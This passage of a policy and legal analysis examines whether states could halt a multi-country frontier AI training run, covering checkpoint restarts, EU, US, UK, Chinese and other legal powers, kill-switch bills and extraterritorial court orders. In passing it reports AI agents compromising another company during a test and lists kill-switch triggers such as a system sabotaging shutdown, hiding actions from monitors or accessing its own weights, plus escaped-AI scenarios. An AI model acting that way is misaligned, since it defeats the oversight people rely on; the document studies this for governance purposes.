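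Those checkpoints were only 50 or 100 steps apart, and the models had already been through pre-training. The tests are therefore little evidence of what would happen if a developer joined layers saved days apart in a model that is 40% trained. If the gap were half an hour, the developer would probably repeat the lost work. It would face a harder choice if the only copy of B's layers outside B were a week old.

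A and C must also be able to read files from a run that had three sites. Many programs save each chip's part separately, so the files match the way the model was originally divided. Tao and colleagues instead label every piece with its place in the complete model so that a different arrangement of chips can load it, but they report no test of a restart on a different arrangement. Engineers could still convert older formats, so an awkward layout would delay the restart but not prevent it.

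### Using and resuming a stopped model

A halt order stops training but doesn't change the saved files. By day 40, the example model has trained on about 6.9 trillion tokens and could already produce text, though it would be weaker than the finished model. Twenty-five chips with 80 GB of memory each can hold its 16-bit weights, and a few more would provide the extra memory needed to run it. If the order forbids only training, the developer could keep using the day-40 model. To prevent that, a government would have to forbid its use or have every usable copy deleted, including those in storage.

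OpenAI chose to pause some of its most advanced training in 2026, without a government order, and later resumed it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said it did this because its agents had compromised another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and because it had early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. It used the time to isolate its training environments, expand its monitoring and study smaller runs.

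OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1 the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI has not disclosed where the large run's chips were or whether the run resumed from a checkpoint. It is also unclear how much training took place before the pause, because OpenAI has not disclosed this and called the run "planned" in August but "restarted" in September.

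The episode is therefore better evidence of whether a company can resume a training program than of whether it can recover a half-trained model. OpenAI also kept its chips, files and staff throughout, which a developer under a halt order might not. Resuming still took considerable work, because engineers had to review each paused workload and decide whether it could safely continue.

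## The legal powers that could stop a run

OpenAI chose to pause its own training in 2026, but State B in the example wants to force a pause and needs a law that lets it do so. The law's wording determines who must obey, what must happen before officials can act, and which activity they can forbid. None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom or China appears to contain an express power to stop the training of an unreleased model. A government that wanted to halt a run in late 2026 would probably have to use older laws on personal data, electricity, sanctions or national emergencies, some of which give it more power over training than the AI laws do.

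### The EU AI Act and unreleased models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The rules bind the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, even if it is based outside the EU. They don't bind a data center operator that only hosts the training.

Three articles matter most here. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model, either because the provider's documents don't settle whether it complies or because the office suspects a systemic risk, roughly a danger on the scale of the whole Union. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the provider

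- take steps to comply with its basic duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

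None of the three measures mentions training, and the last only makes sense for a model that is on the market or about to be. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. On this reading, the Commission could do nothing about the example run on day 40.

The EU's AI Act can also be read as covering models still in training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. According to the Act's preamble, providers know this before training ends because they plan their computing in advance. If the example model is dense, the run passes that level on day 10. Article 55 also requires providers to deal with risks that may come from a model's development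 as well as its use, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run.

These provisions probably let the Commission ask questions during training, but they are a weak basis for ordering a developer to stop, especially if the developer says it will not sell the model in Europe.

The Commission's position is stronger if the model is already on sale, because its guidelines treat further training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer released the day-40 model in the EU and kept training it, the Commission could argue that a pause was a suitable way to reduce a risk it had found. Under Article 93, the Commission can also make a commitment binding if a provider offers it during talks with the AI Office. A developer that offered to pause under pressure could then be held to it.

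### Data protection law

Among European authorities, data protection regulators have the clearest power over training. Under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national regulator can temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data. The ban binds the company that decides how to use the data, or a contractor that processes it, and usually follows a breach of the regulation. Text from the web nearly always includes personal data, and training on it counts as processing. Defying a ban can lead to a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

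Regulators have used such powers against AI training. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its model Grok, and X agreed to suspend the practice. In July 2024, Brazil's regulator ordered Meta to stop using personal data from its platforms for AI training or pay a daily fine. It lifted the ban the next month, after Meta agreed to changes.

These cases are closer to a training halt than anything under the AI Act, but they concerned training data, and a company could comply by leaving out the disputed posts. If B were an EU member state, its regulator could order the example developer to stop training on unlawfully collected personal data, but the developer might filter out that data and continue. The regulator would also need a real data protection problem, because a court would probably strike down a ban whose actual purpose was to stop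 a dangerous model.

### Emergency statutes in the United States

The U.S. president's two best-known economic powers were not written for AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defense contracts ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. In 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering provisions to order reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

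A reporting requirement is much easier to justify under this act than a halt. The most plausible way to stop a run would be to order the operator in A to give its chips to a defense project. This would in effect be a site order, and the developer could continue on other chips. A president could also try to allocate computing away from one named model, but Congress designed the act to get things produced, and the developer would argue that a ban contradicts that purpose. The criminal penalty is small for a company of this size, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, though a court could also order compliance.

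The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is better suited to prohibitions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the order binds anyone subject to American jurisdiction.

A run confined to American companies, buildings and chips would be hard to reach this way. The example run is much more exposed because it depends on sites in two other countries. If A were the United States, the president could forbid the developer from paying the foreign operators in B and C or exchanging data with them. The site in A could still train with half the computing, and it would finish on day 160.

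Courts might limit such an order. The act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers model weights, but that question is unsettled. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs, which suggests that judges may read the act's broad verbs more narrowly than presidents do.

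The Communications Act also lets the president close facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. This would cut A's links to B and C without stopping any chips. The Commerce Department has relied on export law instead, as in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

### What the state frontier laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and all three rely on disclosure and outside scrutiny, not on a power to stop training.

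California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers in the middle of a run. It applies to a company that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. The example developer plans to use just over that amount, so it would be covered from the first day of training. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

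New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Even the stricter version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred only the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois requires audits as well as reports. An auditor who found a run dangerous could document it but couldn't order the developer to stop, though the publicity or a later lawsuit might persuade the developer to do so.

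These laws could still help a government issue a halt order under another statute, because B's officials can't act on day 40 unless they know the run exists and why it might be dangerous.

### Powers of direction in the United Kingdom

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centers as essential services for the first time. *UK data centers in scope of additional cybersecurity oversight under new bill* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that the technology secretary could direct regulators and operators during national security threats. The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) has a separate part on these directions.

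The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026, when the government promised in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* to pass it. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it would cover data centers with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for sites a company runs only for its own use. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee them, and the bill would also cover foreign operators that provide data center services in the UK.

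Whether the bill would cover a site depends on who runs it as well as on its size. In the example, C's roughly 5,300 chips would draw about 7 megawatts, at a plausible 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The bill would cover a UK site of that size if an operator rented it to the developer, but probably not if the developer ran it for its own use.

A direction to an operator would be a site order, or something close to one, but it is less certain that ministers could use it to stop training. The bill protects networks and information systems against attack and failure, and a run that is going smoothly involves neither. Ministers would have to argue that the training itself threatened those systems, which would be more plausible if the model had already broken out of a test environment.

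British ministers already have a broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law isn't enough, they can make temporary regulations to confiscate property or prohibit specified activities, which could include training. They would need evidence that serious harm was at least about to occur. Ministers did not use this part of the act even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

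The regulations lapse within days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. If B were the UK and its site stopped for only 30 days, the example run would finish on day 109, nine days late.

### China and two possible host states

China regulates generative AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Its 2023 interim measures let officials suspend a service that breaks the rules, but the measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures also include rules on training data, which apply to companies that provide a service to the public there.

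Chinese security laws give officials broader powers. The Data Security Law lets the state review data processing on national security grounds. The term "data processing" is broad enough to cover training, and the review's decision is final. For serious violations involving the most sensitive data, officials can order a company to suspend its business. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. A Chinese halt order could therefore be a site order or a company order, and a developer would have little chance of overturning it in court.

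In the United Arab Emirates, ownership may matter more than statutes. The country's national security adviser chairs G42, the Emirati partner in Stargate UAE, and a state investment fund owns part of it. The government could probably stop a site with an informal instruction to the company. Outsiders would find such an instruction hard to classify or even detect, and a foreign developer might have only its contract to rely on.

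Finland's Emergency Powers Act includes powers to ration electricity and control communications networks. To use them, the government and the president must first find that emergency conditions exist, and Parliament then decides whether the powers remain in force. Cutting off a data center's electricity under the act would stop any training there, but lawmakers intended the act for war, serious attacks and economic collapse, and the government would have to connect the run to an emergency of that kind.

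### Orders that stop builders

In October 2026, Finland ordered a Google subsidiary to suspend site work over unfinished environmental assessments, but there was no computing to halt. *Google's Massive Finland AI Bet is Facing Trouble* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Licensing and Supervision Authority told the subsidiary, Tuike Finland Oy, to stop immediately, and by October 23 at the latest. The order covered felling trees, stripping topsoil, quarrying, and building roads and storage areas, but allowed planning and ground surveys to continue.

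The instruction may not have been a binding order. The headline of the authority's announcement uses the Finnish verb *kehottaa*, which is closer to "urges" than "orders", and Google said it would comply with the regulator's guidance.

New York's moratorium also deals with construction. Texas's pause on grid approvals affects construction indirectly, because a company has little reason to finish a new building it can't connect. Neither measure cuts power to a site that is already connected and training. New York's 50-megawatt threshold would also exclude the example run, since even A, the largest site, would need less than 20 megawatts for its 13,500 or so chips.

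These measures can prevent developers from finding enough capacity in one place for a future run. They might also encourage developers to split runs across several jurisdictions, which would make the runs harder to halt later.

A different Texas measure, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, does apply to running computers. It requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them when it would otherwise have to cut off ordinary customers. Officials could disconnect a site only during an electricity shortage, and power would normally return within hours. For an elastic run, the disconnection would be like a very large hardware failure. But the law shows that a government can require a remote off-switch at a data center before an emergency, without deciding anything about AI.

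### Proposals for an emergency shutdown power

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which did not become law, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost. The bill expressly defined this to include stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. State officials could not have shut down a model themselves, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

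Supporters wanted developers to build a way to stop a run before anyone needed one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That objection is fair against the threshold but weaker against the shutdown duty, since the largest runs also take the most preparation to stop cleanly.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

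A federal bill followed in July 2026, when Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer that defied an emergency order for the 86 days that A and C need to finish the example run would owe up to $1.7 billion.

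Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the conduct that could trigger an order under the act: a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitors, gains unauthorized access to its own weights, or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. Any order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first require the company to reduce the system's computing power or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself and would have to preserve the weights, and federal officials could then check compliance by audit or on-site inspection.

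As Anadolu Agency describes it, though, the bill would rarely apply to a run like the example. It covers a company that already offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and a half-trained model earns nothing. The bill followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which, as Reason notes, involved experimental models. Whether the bill would cover such models depends on how broadly officials could define the "system" that earns the money. Training might be covered if each new model counted as a version of the one on sale, but if each counted as a separate system, the developer would be exempt until after release.

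The argument for the bill is that no comparable law exists. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the AI industry has an accelerator and no brake. Newsbeast's Greek report on the bill, *Πανικός για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μετά το περιστατικό με την OpenAI*, repeated the remark. Lieu also called the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic's models awkward, which supports passing a statute designed for the purpose.

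Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the power in time to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expected companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is persuasive for an attack that lasts minutes. Officials would have far more time to stop a training run, which lasts months, but only if the law let them act before the model's release.

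#### The British last-resort powers

British campaigners proposed broader powers, which Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled as New Clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would have let ministers take powers to shut down a data center or an AI system in an emergency. Under the text in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), operators of data centers used for training would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. If an operator broke the rules, ministers could also have received powers to close premises and turn systems off directly. The operator could have gone to the High Court, and Parliament would have received a report within seven days of a shutdown.

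The amendment's shutdown power would have applied more narrowly than its duties. Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The system also had to be already available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A dangerous model still in training would not have met this test, although shutting down a data center because of a deployed system would also have stopped any training there.

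This undercuts one of the main arguments for the amendment. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, said the amendment would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* also reports his view that a country that can't "pull the plug" on its own soil isn't sovereign over AI. The drafters could have met Miotti's aim by adding models in training to the trigger.

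The House of Commons never voted on the clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports three votes during the House's June 16 debate on the bill. Two were on New Clauses 13 and 14. The other was on Amendment 3, according to Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026).

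Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea of an AI kill switch in the House of Lords in September. He called it a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected it, saying that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere (BBC report, relayed by Slashdot in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

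The government is largely right about a finished model on foreign servers, but for a training run with a site in Britain, a shutdown would at least take away computing power. In the example, losing B's site delays the developer by 26 days, which helps a government that needs time to investigate but does little to prevent the model from ever being built.

*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organizations use thousands of models and services at once, so shutting everything down to stop one faulty agent could do more harm than the agent. It proposes instead that companies know exactly what each system can reach, so that they can cut off one without affecting the rest. This is a good argument against switching off a data center that also runs hospital records, but a weaker one against an order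 to stop only one training job.

In October, the government proposed its own new clause instead of a shutdown power. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment, tabled on October 19, as a way to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules are to follow. In a more critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. She adds that the rules could cover a foreign developer because a British energy company used its model. Inspection and testing might uncover a dangerous run, but they would not stop it.

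### Which orders governments could issue now

The table shows the most plausible legal basis for each type of halt order in late 2026. Apart from the data protection powers, nobody has used any of these laws against a training run, so most entries are interpretations that a court might reject.

| Authority | Site order | Company order | Model order |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | None | Possibly a pause in further training of a model already on the EU market | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market |
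| EU member state such as Finland | Electricity or communications controls in a declared emergency | Ban on training with unlawfully processed personal data | Possibly deletion, after a data protection breach |
| United States | Reallocation of chips to defense work | Ban on dealings with foreign sites in a declared emergency | Export controls on access and transfer |
| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations, for up to 30 days at a time | The same regulations, or data protection law | The same regulations |
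| China | Communications restrictions or suspension of business | Suspension of business or a security review | Suspension of a public service |
| United Arab Emirates | State influence over the operator | Contract terms, if the state's companies have any | No clear basis |

Site orders are the easiest to carry out, but most of the available legal grounds require an emergency, and a merely worrying run may not count as one. Model orders have the firmest legal basis where the model is already on sale, but by then the training a government wanted to stop may be over.

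If A were the United States and B were Finland, Finnish officials would have no ready-made power to order a halt on day 40. They could look for a data protection breach, ask Parliament for emergency powers, or persuade the Commission to open talks with the developer. Each could easily take weeks, and the run needs only 60 more days.

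## Whether an order against one site forbids the run elsewhere

Once state B has a legal basis for stopping the site on its territory, the developer needs to know whether the sites in A and C may continue the run. That depends on how B words the order and whether B can enforce it against anyone outside its borders.

### Three versions of B's order

Suppose a separate operator owns the site in B and rents it to the developer. B's officials could write any of these orders:

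- a switch-off order, which tells the operator to shut down the site
- a local order, which tells the developer to stop training in B
- a worldwide order, which tells the developer to stop training this model anywhere

| Order | Whom it binds | May A and C continue? | Is moving B's share there a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-off | The operator in B | Yes | No |
| Local | The developer, for its work in B | Yes | No, unless the order also forbids the transfer |
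| Worldwide | The developer, wherever it trains | Not under B's law, though A's and C's laws may allow it | Yes, and so is any further training |

A switch-off order only deprives the developer of one site. The developer may move B's work to A and C, or even rent another building in B. If the run is rigid, the chips in A and C will also stop, but for technical rather than legal reasons, and the developer may restart them.

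Even an order this simple can be slow to enforce if the operator resists. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its company's control. If companies didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting the grid connection may not be enough, because backup power kept data centers running in two recent events. A training site is easier to find than an escaped system, but it may well have backup generators too.

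A local order keeps the run out of other buildings in B, but its wording can be disputed. A site that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning computes no gradients, so the developer might argue that the site isn't training. Engineers in B might also keep directing the work in A and C remotely. B could address both problems by forbidding anyone in B to contribute to the run in any way, which would still regulate only what happens on its own territory.

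B might also add a clause that forbids the developer to move the work. Over the remaining 60 days, A was due to do 30% of the run's total planned computing and C 12%. If the clause held them to those amounts, the run would end at 82% of the plan. An elastic program that automatically redistributed B's share could break the clause before the developer's lawyers had read it. But the clause limits what the developer may do in A and C, so B would need the same legal authority for it as for a worldwide order.

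The worldwide order forbids the developer to continue training the model anywhere. It does not directly bind the operators in A and C, which merely lose a customer if the developer obeys. B would have to define "this model" carefully, because otherwise the developer could load the day-40 weights, change the data mix and call the result a new model.

### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

If B orders a halt worldwide, it is trying to make a rule for other countries' territory, so it needs a recognized connection with what it regulates. Four of the accepted grounds for such a connection could be relevant.

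B has a partial claim over the run based on territory. The site in B completed 12 of the 40 percent of training done so far, and B could argue that the run is a single activity that took place partly within its borders. The claim weakens once the developer leaves B, because all further training happens elsewhere.

Nationality gives B very little authority over the run elsewhere, because the developer is A's company. B could order its own citizens to stop working on the run, including engineers who live in A, but the developer could replace most of them.

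The effects ground covers foreign conduct that causes substantial harm inside the state. In competition cases, EU courts ask whether the effects are immediate, substantial and foreseeable. On day 40 the example model has harmed nobody in B, and it may never do so if the developer doesn't release it. B would need evidence about this particular model, such as tests showing that it could already attack power networks.

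The protective ground, which concerns a state's security and other vital interests, suits B better. States have traditionally used it against people who forge their currency or spy on them from abroad, and they can act before the damage is done. But almost any government could make the same claim about almost any frontier run, and A and C would be slow to accept a principle that let every country halt training on their soil.

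Even a well-founded halt order may be unenforceable abroad, because courts generally refuse to enforce another state's penal, tax or regulatory orders, although they often enforce foreign judgments between private parties. The US Supreme Court stated the rule for penal laws in 1825. Australia's High Court applied similar reasoning in 1988, when it refused to stop the publication in Australia of *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, because it saw the British government's claim as an attempt to protect that government's own interests.

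Because a halt order is an exercise of government power and a fine for ignoring it is a penalty, a court in A or C would probably refuse to enforce either for B, without considering whether the model was dangerous. Treaties and regional law can change this. If B and C were both EU members, for example, a decision by the lead data protection regulator would apply to the developer's operations in both countries.

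### If the home state gives the order

State A can issue a worldwide order without showing any effect on its territory or threat to its security, because the developer is a State A company. The US Supreme Court upheld this kind of authority in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). An American living in France had ignored an order to come home and testify. The court allowed the government to collect his fines from his property in the United States, so no official had to act in France to collect them.

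A can enforce its order in the same way, through the developer's property and managers at home. It can't enforce it this way against foreign operators in B and C, but it wouldn't normally need to, because those operators rent out chips and don't run the training themselves.

The American directive of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models shows how quickly an order in one country can take effect abroad. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the directive reached the company on June 12, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models late that day. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day. Customers worldwide lost and regained the models without any American official acting outside the United States.

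A similar ban on access by foreign nationals could break up the example run. If A imposed one on a model in training, it might cover any foreign technician in B or C who could access the weights. The developer would have to lock out those technicians or move the whole run to A, where half of its computing is.

Some members of Congress want much harsher penalties. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile commentary by Heffernan, describes a bill that would pause all training, modification and fine-tuning of systems that had used 10²⁵ or more operations. A company that broke the pause would lose its federal charter and could forfeit its assets, and senior staff could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has not had a hearing or a vote. If a law like this applied to American companies' work abroad, few developers would risk continuing at a foreign site.

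President Trump's threat against data centers abroad relies on the same connection between a state and its companies, but Meta and Google already have agreements for foreign sites, according to 444's *Trump megtiltja az amerikai cégeknek, hogy külföldön építsenek adatközpontokat* (2026).

### What courts have said about worldwide orders

A court with authority over a company must still decide how much of the world its order should cover. Svantesson (2024), in *Global content orders*, calls this "scope of jurisdiction". No court has considered this question for a training run. The closest decisions concern search results and social media posts, where one company can also change what happens in every country from a single place.

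The most encouraging case for B comes from Canada. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabeling its product and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and went on selling through its websites. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages. In 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's sites from its results worldwide.

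In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed Google's appeal by seven judges to two. The lower courts had found that they had authority over Google because it did business in the province, and Google did not dispute this. The majority held that a court with such authority over a company can control its conduct anywhere in the world if the order would not work otherwise. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would have achieved little. The majority also noted that Google had to act only in the place from which it controlled its search engine.

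This reasoning fits the example run quite well, because the developer does business in B and controls all three sites centrally, and an order limited to B would delay the model without preventing it.

The trial judge also wrote that a court can, for example, tell a warehouse to stop shipping a manufacturer's goods, even though customers around the world will then go without them. B's site is in much the same position as the warehouse. If an order to switch off the site stalls the chips in A and C, that effect abroad doesn't take the order outside B's authority.

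The comparison is weaker on the burden of complying and on the values at stake. Google didn't claim that removing the sites would cause it any real inconvenience or expense, and it already removed other results for legal reasons. A developer would lose weeks of work by tens of thousands of chips. Google also accepted that most countries would probably regard selling pirated products as wrong, so the majority dismissed the risk of offending other countries as theoretical. Countries have no such agreement about halting AI training, and A or C may want the model.

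The two dissenting judges agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have used it, partly because the supposedly temporary order had in effect decided the case. A long halt could also in effect decide a developer's case, because its model might be out of date by the time a court found in its favor.

Google obeyed the Canadian order and then sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the judge temporarily barred Equustek from enforcing the order in the United States. The decision is of limited use to a developer because Equustek did not defend the case and the judge relied only on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. He expressly left aside free speech and the respect that courts owe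 to other countries' laws. A company training its own model would have trouble using Section 230 and would need a different argument.

The California ruling didn't release Google from its duties in Canada either. The Canadian Supreme Court had said that Google could ask to have the order changed if obeying it meant breaking another country's law. Google asked in 2018, and a judge in British Columbia refused, because American law allowed Google to list the sites but did not require it to. The developer in the example would have the same problem. A and C permit it to train the model, but presumably neither requires it to, so it could obey B without breaking the law anywhere.

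European and Australian courts have been more cautious. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can have certain links removed from the results of searches for their names. France's data protection regulator fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove such links from all versions of its search engine. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that EU law required removal only from the versions for EU countries. The court saw no sign that EU lawmakers had chosen to go further. Google also had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions.

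Zalnieriute (2020) stresses that the court did not rule out worldwide removal, although many people took the ruling as a victory for Google. A national authority can still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. So a European regulator's order to stop using certain personal data at all three sites would not automatically fail, but the regulator would have to justify its reach.

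A training run is harder to divide by country than search results are. Google can show different results in Paris and New York, but the developer cannot stop training for people in B and continue for everyone else, because every step changes the same weights. It could promise to keep the finished model out of B. A court that wanted to limit the order's effect abroad might accept that promise instead of a worldwide halt, unless the danger came from the training itself or from a model that could cause harm across borders.

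The Australian case began with a video of a man stabbing a bishop in a Sydney church in April 2024. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, told X to remove 65 posts that showed it. X blocked them in Australia, but people there could still see them through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, so the regulator wanted X to hide the posts from everyone. In its submissions, the regulator pointed out that X already removed posts worldwide when its own policies called for it.

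In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to block certain posts worldwide. The law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the posts from users in Australia, and he thought a worldwide block went further than that. It would have made Australian law govern a foreign company's conduct in the United States and in every country where it had servers. He held that Parliament would have had to state such an intention clearly. He accepted that X could easily have justified removing the posts voluntarily, but that did not settle what the law could make it do. For the same reason, OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in 2026 gives no foreign government a right to order such a pause.

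If B's courts took this approach, a law that allowed officials to "stop dangerous training" would probably cover only training in B. To halt training elsewhere, officials would need a law that expressly mentioned conduct abroad. Justice Kennett also gave weight to undisputed expert evidence that an American court would not enforce the order. Courts hesitate to give orders they can't enforce, and B's judges would know that courts in A and C would probably refuse to enforce their order too.

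Other parts of his reasoning would help B. The stabbing video was available on other platforms, so a worldwide block on X could not have kept it from anyone determined to find it. In the example, only the developer is training the model, so stopping all three sites would stop the work. X's foreign users had no connection with Australia, whereas the weights in A and C contain 40 days of B's work. The decision was preliminary, and the regulator dropped the case the following month, so no court gave a final ruling on the point.

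### Pressure that needs no authority over A and C

B can also threaten to keep the finished model off its market if the developer goes on training in A and C. The ban would apply only to sales in B, so B would not have to order a worldwide halt or claim any power over the other sites. A developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion, 4% of it from B, would risk €2 billion a year. The threat is much weaker if B is a small market, or if the developer wants the model mainly for its own research.

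The government can act immediately against assets and staff in B. It can collect fines from local bank accounts, seize equipment, and prosecute people in B who continue to help the run.

Brazil used several of these methods against X in 2024. The company had ignored court orders to block certain accounts and had closed its Brazilian office. The Supreme Court blocked X nationwide and froze the local funds of Starlink, a satellite internet provider with the same controlling owner. X complied and paid its fines, and service returned in October, less than six weeks after the block began. But the dispute was about posts, and Brazil is a very large market for X, so a smaller country trying to stop a training run abroad could expect less success.

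A country that supplies the chips can also restrict their use abroad through conditions in its export licenses. American export law continues to apply to controlled chips after they leave the United States, so a license can limit who uses them in C and for what. An operator that breaks the conditions risks penalties and may not be able to buy more chips.

The November 2026 rule on renting American chips to Chinese companies affected foreign data centers within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia told server makers to stop deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Banks held back about $500 million in credit from Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with a contract to supply ByteDance. Suppliers and lenders reacted to the risk before the new licensing system was properly working, and one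 cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a license.

This kind of pressure works better on future data centers than on a run in progress. The rule gives cloud providers 90 days to apply for a license. If a similar rule came into force on day 40 of the example run, that period would end on day 130, after A and C had finished the model on day 126. Stopping deliveries also wouldn't switch off chips already installed.

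To stop a run quickly, the exporting country would need to have put a condition in the export license from the start, such as a requirement that the operator end any training the exporter has ordered to stop. The November rule concerns who rents the chips and includes no such requirement. Such a condition would make the most difference if B were the United States and C used American chips. B could then threaten C's operator directly, even though neither the operator nor the developer was American.

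Export controls can also put pressure on governments. The data center moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to Heffernan. If it passed, C would have to adopt comparable laws or lose its supply of American chips. The bill had not become law by early November, when Sanders again called for a national moratorium.

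### What host states object to

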